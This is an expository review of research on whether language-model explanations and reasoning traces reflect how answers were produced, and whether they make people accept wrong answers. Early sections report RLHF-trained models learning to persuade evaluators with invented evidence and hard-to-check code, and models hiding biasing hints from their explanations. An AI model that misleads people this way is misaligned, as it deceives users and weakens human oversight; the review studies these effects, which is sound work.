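Language models learn to write by predicting text that people have written. This training makes them fluent on almost any subject, including ones they often get wrong, but it doesn't teach them to report what produced their answers. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) points out that the human explanations in the training text often omit causes, and that people may write explanations more to convince others than to describe how they made a decision.

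In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This would make models more accurate if people approved only correct answers. But when people can't check an answer, they may approve it because it sounds convincing, and training can then produce more convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

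*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and 35 people had three minutes to judge each response. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could test it. For the stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they simulated human approval by rewarding code that passed the two simplest tests.

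| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Overreliance rose even though the models' accuracy barely changed. Each story question had two possible answers, so people who got 58.5% of their judgments wrong did worse than they would have by guessing.

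After training, the model's arguments about stories were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. But its programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated loops. The students resorted to writing their own tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. Training for approval can evidently produce output that is both persuasive and hard to process.

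Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training software cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 482. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded.

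Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in the general-preferences version, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators cannot read everything either. Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluations, so we don't know whether people would accept more of the repaired model's wrong answers. They also found that about a third of the programming problems had been cut short and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

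The original experiment still shows that people accept more wrong answers when training rewards a model for sounding right and gives it little chance to be right, but it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in commercial systems. Chandna and his coauthors accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

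### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin's team tested for unfaithful explanations by asking GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 the same questions with and without a feature that should not affect the answer. In one version, the user added "I think the answer is A but I'm curious to hear what you think." In another, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). If a model switched to the answer the feature favored and its explanation did not mention the feature, the explanation had left out something that influenced the result.

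When these features pointed to wrong answers, accuracy on 13 sets of reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. When asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence, Claude normally said that Rooney plays soccer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of soccer. When the examples favored (A), it said that "eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf, and answered that the sentence was implausible.

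Some of the unfaithful explanations contained sound reasoning, particularly when the question was open to interpretation. In others, the problem was visible only when two answers were compared. Turpin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 who was trying to buy drugs, a Black man asking about prices or a White woman fidgeting with her pockets. The model named the man and gave his question about prices as the reason. When they swapped the details, it named the man again and gave his fidgeting as the reason. A user who saw only one of these explanations might find it reasonable.

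Chen and colleagues extended this method in 2025 to models trained to produce long reasoning traces, using six kinds of hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the same six kinds. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of those cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, it was 53.9% for hints that exploit a tendency to agree with the user and 35.5% for those that exploit a tendency to be consistent.

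A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final replies. The gap matters because many users read only the reply. Young suggests that models recognize the influence of a hint and suppress it in the reply. Alternatively, the reply may leave out the hint because it is a short version of the reasoning and omits many things.

These percentages are rough because they depend on how the cases are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The steps it does contain might be accurate, much as a doctor's notes can give the real grounds for a diagnosis without recording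 that a colleague suggested it first. But a reader who assumes that only the stated steps influenced the answer would still be mistaken.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" with "Yes." At least one of these answers must be wrong, and something other than the comparison probably influences them.

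### Traces that help models more than readers

A trace might improve a model's answers even if its content makes no sense as an argument. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models learned only from mazes and their solutions. Others also learned to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving the path. A third group learned from A* traces that belonged to different mazes. A* has exact rules, so a program could check every step of the traces the models produced.

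| Training data | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | none written |
| Solutions and matching traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Solutions and traces from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Irrelevant traces therefore helped about as much as correct ones. On another type of maze, models trained with irrelevant traces scored 89.1%, against 56.2% for those trained with correct ones. Models trained on matching traces sometimes produced an invalid trace and still solved the maze. In a separate test on problems longer than those in training, only 51.8% of the correct solutions to the hardest mazes followed a valid trace.

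This is strong evidence that a trace can be useful without being meaningful, but much weaker evidence that the traces of commercial models are meaningless. The maze models were tiny, wrote in a code of coordinates and costs, and produced irrelevant traces because the researchers had trained them to. A large model trained on human explanations may well use the content of what it writes.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, compared what helps a model with what people find easy to follow. They trained models to answer questions such as where a man worked while he also held another job. Training on DeepSeek R1's raw traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B. The researchers then showed 100 people five examples each, with 25 people seeing each type of text. GPT-4o-mini had written the summaries and post-hoc explanations,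 and a set of rules had generated short traces that were correct by construction. Ratings ran from 1 to 5:

| | R1 trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Rule-based trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| There were no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

The ratings support the suspicion that premise 3, that model reasoning reads smoothly, fits summaries and post-hoc explanations better than raw traces. The row on gaps is the most striking, because people saw fewer gaps in GPT-4o-mini's summaries than in the original traces, although a summary can hardly contain more of the reasoning than the original. They seem to have judged completeness partly by how easy the text was to follow.

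### When a model needs its written steps

The case for traces is that some problems are too long for a model to solve without writing down intermediate results. If the model has to use what it writes, the text is more likely to reveal how it reached the answer. Anthropic's *Measuring faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought reasoning* (2023) supported part of this. Researchers added mistakes to traces or paraphrased them and checked whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the trace for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), more recent work by Emmons and colleagues found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

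Du's team measured how much each step matters by stopping a trace before and after the step and having the model finish it 50 times from each point. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

advantage = P(original answer | trace including the step) − P(original answer | trace before the step)

In one geometry problem, a sentence suggesting that point A might be misplaced raised this probability from about 52% to about 94%, because it uncovered a sign error. A similar earlier sentence, suggesting that the problem might be set up wrongly, had no effect. Responses to hard competition problems almost always contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability, while responses to easier problems contained one less often. This fits the idea that written reasoning matters more on harder problems.

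Du and colleagues also found that many successful responses were more likely than not to succeed from the first step. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. That goes too far, because the model could still write out its reasoning each time it finished the response, and it may have needed some written steps, even if not those particular ones.

A reader can know that a trace matters without knowing which parts of it matter. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, capable models scored somewhat higher than a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score. A model trained specifically for the task did well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but much worse on those that ended in a right one.

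### Can people tell which steps mattered?

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave people a similar task. They took traces that DeepSeek R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school math problems, and tested how each sentence depended on earlier ones:

1. Choose a target sentence and delete one earlier sentence, leaving everything else before the target in place.
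2. Have the model write the target sentence again, with randomness switched off so that only the deletion can change the result.
3. Ask another language model to rate how similar the new sentence is to the original, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less means that the deleted sentence influenced the target, and a rating of 8 or more means that it did not. The researchers discarded anything in between.

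This is a counterfactual test because it depends on what the model would have written without the earlier sentence. Each of the 50 questions showed a trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. Participants also saw how the target would begin without that sentence. All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and could earn a bonus for doing well.

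Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did those who used AI more often. Spending longer on a question did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy differed greatly between models, at 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's.

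One published example shows what the test measures. James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the question is how many meters he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that filler the model starts its next sentence differently, with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting the more obvious choice, the earlier sentence that states the length of each sprint, makes little difference because the original problem also gives the length.

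A participant who picks the sentence about the sprint's length gets the question wrong, but has correctly identified what supports the target. Readers need to be able to identify that support to check whether an argument is sound. The test also measures changes in the next sentence, not the final answer, which might have been 540 meters either way. Someone who only wants to know whether 540 is right can multiply 3 by 3 by 60, so failing this test hardly matters for them.

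Faithfulness matters more to a reader who can't check the answer and relies on an impression that the model worked through the problem carefully. That impression is an assumption about the model's process, and Levy and colleagues give good reason to doubt that people can infer that process from the text. Even so, such a reader would gain more from knowing how often the model is right on similar problems than from knowing accurately how each sentence influenced the next.

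### Explanations that are not genuine

A more basic test is whether people notice when a model has made up its reasons. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had GPT models suggest headlines for news articles with various kinds of explanation, including some the researchers had told the model to make false. Ninety-nine people rated each response on whether it made sense, whether it was useful and whether they trusted the assistant, then ranked groups of responses by trustworthiness.

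People ranked the fake explanations below ordinary ones when they saw responses side by side. But when they rated responses one at a time, which is how chatbot users normally see them, the type of explanation made no significant difference to any of the three ratings, and the average was close to 4 out of 5. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations when they can compare them with something, but are poor at it otherwise.

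The study is less conclusive about faithfulness than this suggests. Nobody checked whether the ordinary explanations reflected how the model had chosen its headlines, so "genuine" means only that the researchers had not asked for a false explanation. People may have ranked the fake ones lower because they were less relevant or less plausible. They could not use those signs to detect an unfaithful explanation that is also a good argument, like the working for 17 × 23.

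## Explanations and overreliance: what user studies found

Long before chatbots, researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes. If the advice came with reasons, people could reject it when those reasons made no sense. Early experiments looked promising, because people made more accurate decisions with explained advice than alone.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in nearly all of these experiments, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51.1% of the reviews correctly, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI by itself 87.0%. This is a problem because an explanation can then raise people's scores just by making them accept more of the AI's advice, as explanation A did in the invented example.

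### The first tests

To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants did one of three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, or answering 20 logic questions from a Law School Admission Test (LSAT) preparation book. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and learned after each answer whether they had been right.

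Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation. No software of the time could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them. The researcher condensed the book's own explanation to at most two sentences for right answers, and made up a supporting argument of similar tone and length for wrong ones. Of the explanations in the early studies, the LSAT ones are the most like what a chatbot now writes.

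On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. But on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show.

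The book reviews were an exception, since people who saw explanations there did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task themselves and learned to rely on it less. The book-review participants were also the most likely to say they had ignored the AI.

The researchers also tried giving the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to follow doubtful advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because someone who doubts the advice still has to find the right answer. Even so, on the LSAT, 63% of those who saw these explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence.

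Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Everyone saw the same predictions, but some people also saw the formula, while others saw only which apartment features it used.

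The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the formula could see the reason for this mistake, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the inflated price less than people who could not see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, being able to see the formula made no significant difference to how far people departed from the prediction.

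The likely reason is that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and the formula no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the price less, but there was no significant difference among those who got the message. This kind of overreliance seems to have come from giving people too much to process, so it has little to do with smooth reading.

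Later studies of these older kinds of explanation have often found no benefit. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), for example, compared advice alone with advice explained by important features, similar examples or both. None of the explanations improved any form of reliance.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations had failed to reduce overreliance because using them was too much work. In their account, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

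They tested this with mazes, which they could make harder by making them bigger. Participants had to say which of four possible exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in a pilot study. In some versions, it also highlighted its path through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

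The first experiment had 340 participants. In small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall.

The second experiment replaced the highlighting with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". The directions contain the same information, but the reader has to trace every step on the maze to check them. People accepted more wrong answers with written directions than with highlighting, and about as many as with no explanation.

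A small exploratory experiment made the errors more obvious by turning the path blue where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this accepted none of the wrong answers. This shows that people reject an answer when they can plainly see it is wrong. However, the software could color the path only because it already had the error's location. A chatbot that could mark the faulty step in its solution to an integral could presumably correct that step instead.

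In a fourth experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and the higher bonus also reduced how many wrong suggestions they accepted. This is unsurprising because, if the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer earns at most 10 cents on average with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one.

These results complicate the fluency argument, because the highlighted path was much easier to take in than the written directions yet led to less overreliance. But in a maze, a path that is easy to see is also easy to check. Written reasoning can be easy to read but hard to check, like the summary that left out most of the working for the integral.

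### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to the certificate for a hard computational problem. Working out whether three colors are enough to color a network so that no two connected points match may take a very long time, but checking a proposed coloring takes only a quick look at each connection. Similarly, a path through a maze is easier to check than to find.

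A valid path through the maze proves that the exit can be reached, but a path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that it can't, because there may be another route. Similarly, finding the sign error in the integral shows that the worked solution fails, but the reader still has to work out the right answer.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, including the mazes and trivia questions, people and the AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 cases, two of them from Bansal's study, but in those three cases people did as well without the explanations.

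This pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, and some of their decisions are debatable. They decided that the LSAT arguments did not allow it, although a careful reader can sometimes find a flaw in an argument. They also say that verification is a matter of degree and depends partly on the person. A full solution to the integral lets someone who knows calculus verify the answer, but it helps the high school graduates in the study by Palod and colleagues much less.

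The maze results suggest that being able to verify an answer is not enough. Written directions made checking possible in principle, but people made little use of them. In small mazes, a highlighted path made checking easy, but people could find the exit without it. The two accounts are therefore fairly compatible: an explanation has to make checking possible, and also much less work than solving the problem.

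Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to individual decisions. A user who can check that 17 × 23 is 391 doesn't need to know how the AI found the answer. Most explanations in the studies they surveyed described what had influenced the model, such as the words in a review that counted most. This information rarely shows a user whether a particular answer is right.

### Making people think first

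Another approach is to keep the explanation the same and change when people see it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses make doctors think before settling on a diagnosis. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of the reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavor.

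Two groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three other groups met an obstacle first:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to decide for themselves, and could then change their answer after seeing the suggestion.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the picture.

Taken together, the obstacles significantly reduced overreliance, though people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more.

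It is less clear that the obstacles helped people tell good advice from bad. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the obstacles also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice. In signal detection terms, that would be at least partly a change in how readily people accepted advice. The experiment also can't show what effect the explanations had, because everyone who had the AI's help saw them.

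### Explanations from language models

The explanations in these studies were mostly highlights, formulas and short notes, whereas language models produce paragraphs that argue for an answer, usually without being asked. In an early test of such explanations, Si and colleagues (2024) had people check facts with a model's help. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), the study had only 16 people in each condition. It found that explanations increased reliance, including on wrong answers, and that contradictions within an explanation could reduce this overreliance.

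Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and math questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of them. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer (5.97). People asked ChatGPT follow-up questions in 47 cases and gave a different final answer in only three.

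The main experiment was preregistered and had 308 participants. Each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. An AI called Theta also answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some of Theta's answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants did not learn whether their own answers were right.

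ChatGPT wrote the explanations in response to prompts asking why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They are therefore post hoc, much like the ones Palod and colleagues used. In the table, "agreed" is the share of cases in which people gave the same answer as Theta. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| | Agreed, Theta right | Agreed, Theta wrong | People's answers correct | d' | c |
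|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

People who saw only Theta's answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. To find ones that people could not answer from memory, they kept only those that fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study got right. For most of these, the wrong answer sounds more plausible. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often people accept wrong answers in everyday use, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

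Adding an explanation made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase for wrong answers was 4.6 points, or about 1.4 standard errors if the answers are treated as independent, which is not convincing by itself. But when sources were also present, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points, or about 2.4 standard errors. Together, the two comparisons are fairly good evidence that explanations increased overreliance.

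The last two columns separate readiness to accept (c) from discrimination (d'). By the same rough calculation, the explanation alone changed c by about three standard errors and d' by only one. Sources alone clearly improved d' and hardly changed c. The explanations worked like explanation A in the invented example, and the sources more like explanation B.

Explanations also made answers seem better justified. Without explanations or sources, people rated the justification for a right answer at 2.58 out of 7 and for a wrong one at 2.81. With an explanation, the ratings rose to 5.52 and 5.51, so people found wrong answers about as well justified as right ones. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong, the share who wrote one fell from 65.3% to 27.6%. This fits Trout's suggestion that people stop looking once an explanation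 feels right.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million, roughly half of South America's total of about 430 million. People agreed with the wrong answer in 69.7% of cases when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. An explanation's content can therefore expose an error. But people still agreed with the wrong answer in most of the self-contradictory cases, even though the explanations were short and needed no special knowledge.

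The comparison involves only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on explanations and sources, which they assigned at random.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful or more suspicious. The links were also all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources.

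Three experiments from 2026 had mixed results. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by different styles of explanation. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations, and much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy did not change meaningfully. The breakdown into right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs confirming.

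In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but confidence still rose. The study was small (about 27 participants, judging from its test statistics), and the explanation may have had less left to change because people had already seen the AI's answer.

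*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Written explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 16% (95% confidence interval 0% to 33%), which came to 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. People were not measurably worse at overriding wrong advice. However, the benefit is only just statistically significant, and an experiment that found such a small benefit could have missed a harm.

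### Pooled results

The available meta-analyses measure how explanations affect average performance, not overreliance. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% CI 0.01 to 0.16) compared with the same advice alone. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the prediction.

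By comparison, people given advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice rather than the explanations. An average effect close to zero can also hide a rise in overreliance, as it did on the beer reviews.

A broader meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in 2024 covered 74 studies and 370 effect sizes. On average, people and AI working together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and providing explanations did not change this.

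Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the same studies and argued that most of them gave people no chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 ever told participants the correct answer after each case. The effect of this feedback seemed to depend on whether there were explanations:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (Hedges' g) | 95% interval | Effect sizes |
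|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Explanations and feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, since someone who repeatedly learns that a persuasive explanation was wrong has reason to be more skeptical of the next one.

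The evidence for it is thin, however. None of the 74 studies gave feedback to only some of its participants, so the studies with feedback may differ from the rest in many other ways. The negative figure in the first row compares the human and AI together with the better of the two alone. A person who sometimes overrules a more accurate AI will do worse than that AI with or without an explanation, so the figure doesn't mean that explanations made people worse.

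### What separates harm from help

The studies found fairly consistently that explanations that only support the AI's answer do little for accuracy on average. Several also found that people became more confident or more satisfied without becoming noticeably more accurate. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether explanations do harm comes from differences in what researchers measured. On the LSAT questions, explanations seem harmless when judged by overall accuracy, but harmful when judged by results on the questions the AI got wrong.

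Among the studies that looked separately at wrong answers, the best predictor of whether explanations helped people reject them seems to be whether the explanations contained a visible error. In the mazes they always did, because a path to the wrong exit had to cross a wall. The LSAT explanations usually had no visible error, because the researcher had written a reasonable-sounding argument for every option. Most of the wrong explanations in Kim's experiment had none either, but people rejected more answers when an explanation contained a visible contradiction. Sources also helped, because they gave people evidence that could conflict with what the AI had written.

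The reader's existing knowledge also matters. Highlighted words don't prove that a book review is positive, but most people can tell by reading it, so participants could compare the AI's judgment with their own. People couldn't do this for most of the questions in Kim's experiment, and neither could most users who ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer.

Feedback may also help, but not reliably. Bansal and colleagues told people after every question whether they had been right, and paid them for accuracy, yet explanations made them worse at rejecting wrong advice on two of the three tasks. People seemed to learn from the AI's mistakes only on the book reviews, where the mistakes were apparently easy to see.

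## Reasoning traces and the acceptance of wrong answers

A reasoning trace might help readers more than a post-hoc explanation because it may show the model's mistake. Two experiments from 2026 compared people who saw a trace with people who saw only the answer. The trace group judged the AI's answers more accurately in one experiment but scored lower in the other.

### Judging answers to exam problems

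Palod and colleagues divided their participants into five groups of about 25. Each person judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of which R1 had answered correctly. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of it, a post-hoc explanation arguing for the answer, or arguments both for and against the answer. In the table, d' measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they were readier to accept answers.

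| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

(The paper's main text puts accuracy in the answer-only group at 53.8%, but the acceptance rates imply the 53.1% given in its appendix.)

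In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and the same share of wrong ones, so their judgments became more accurate. Post-hoc explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by 4. Palod and colleagues conclude that both traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct. That conclusion roughly fits the results for post-hoc explanations, but not those for traces.

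Two other statements in the paper conflict with its results. The introduction says that traces significantly increased "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but this share was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and was lower with a trace, at 41.9%. The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. The summary did both too, though by smaller margins. By the usual measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, the trace (0.57) did as well as the two-sided explanation (0.54).

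### How much the sample can show

All these differences are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. If the judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the trace's effect on overreliance would run from a 14-point decrease to a 14-point increase. The true interval is probably wider, since each person made eight judgments and some people accept answers more readily than others. The study therefore doesn't rule out substantial harm from traces. An experiment would need about 375 judgments of wrong answers in each group, nearly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 54% to 64%.

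The evidence that traces raised acceptance of right answers is stronger, since the difference of 14.6 points is about 2.2 standard errors. But that rise by itself could mean that the trace informed people, persuaded them, or both. Compared with the answer-only group, d' and c each changed by about 1.6 standard errors, so the data can't separate the two effects. With the post-hoc explanation, c changed by 1.8 standard errors and d' by 1.1. This looks more like persuasion, and it agrees with the larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which post-hoc explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

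The tests in the appendix allow for differences between people and between problems, but they compare every other group with the two-sided group, so none compares the trace with the answer alone. Two of the 12 tests on people's judgments were significant. The odds of a correct judgment were 28% lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation (p = 0.032), and the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided post-hoc explanation as with the two-sided one (p = 0.017).

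Neither result is strong. Palod and colleagues apparently made no correction for running many tests, and in a simpler comparison in the same appendix, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, with a confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. The two-sided explanation and the trace also did not differ significantly on any of the three measures of judgment. Accuracy was almost identical with the two (odds ratio 1.01), so a direct test of the trace against the answer alone would probably have given much the same result as the test of the two-sided explanation.

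### Readers who said they knew the answer

Before seeing the AI's answer to each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might be able to work it out with more time, or could not solve the problem. The next table gives the share of correct judgments at each level. The brackets show the number of judgments behind each percentage, which the published percentages are detailed enough to recover.

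| | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (35) | 47.4% (97) | 46.7% (60) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (11) | 61.7% (94) | 58.9% (95) |
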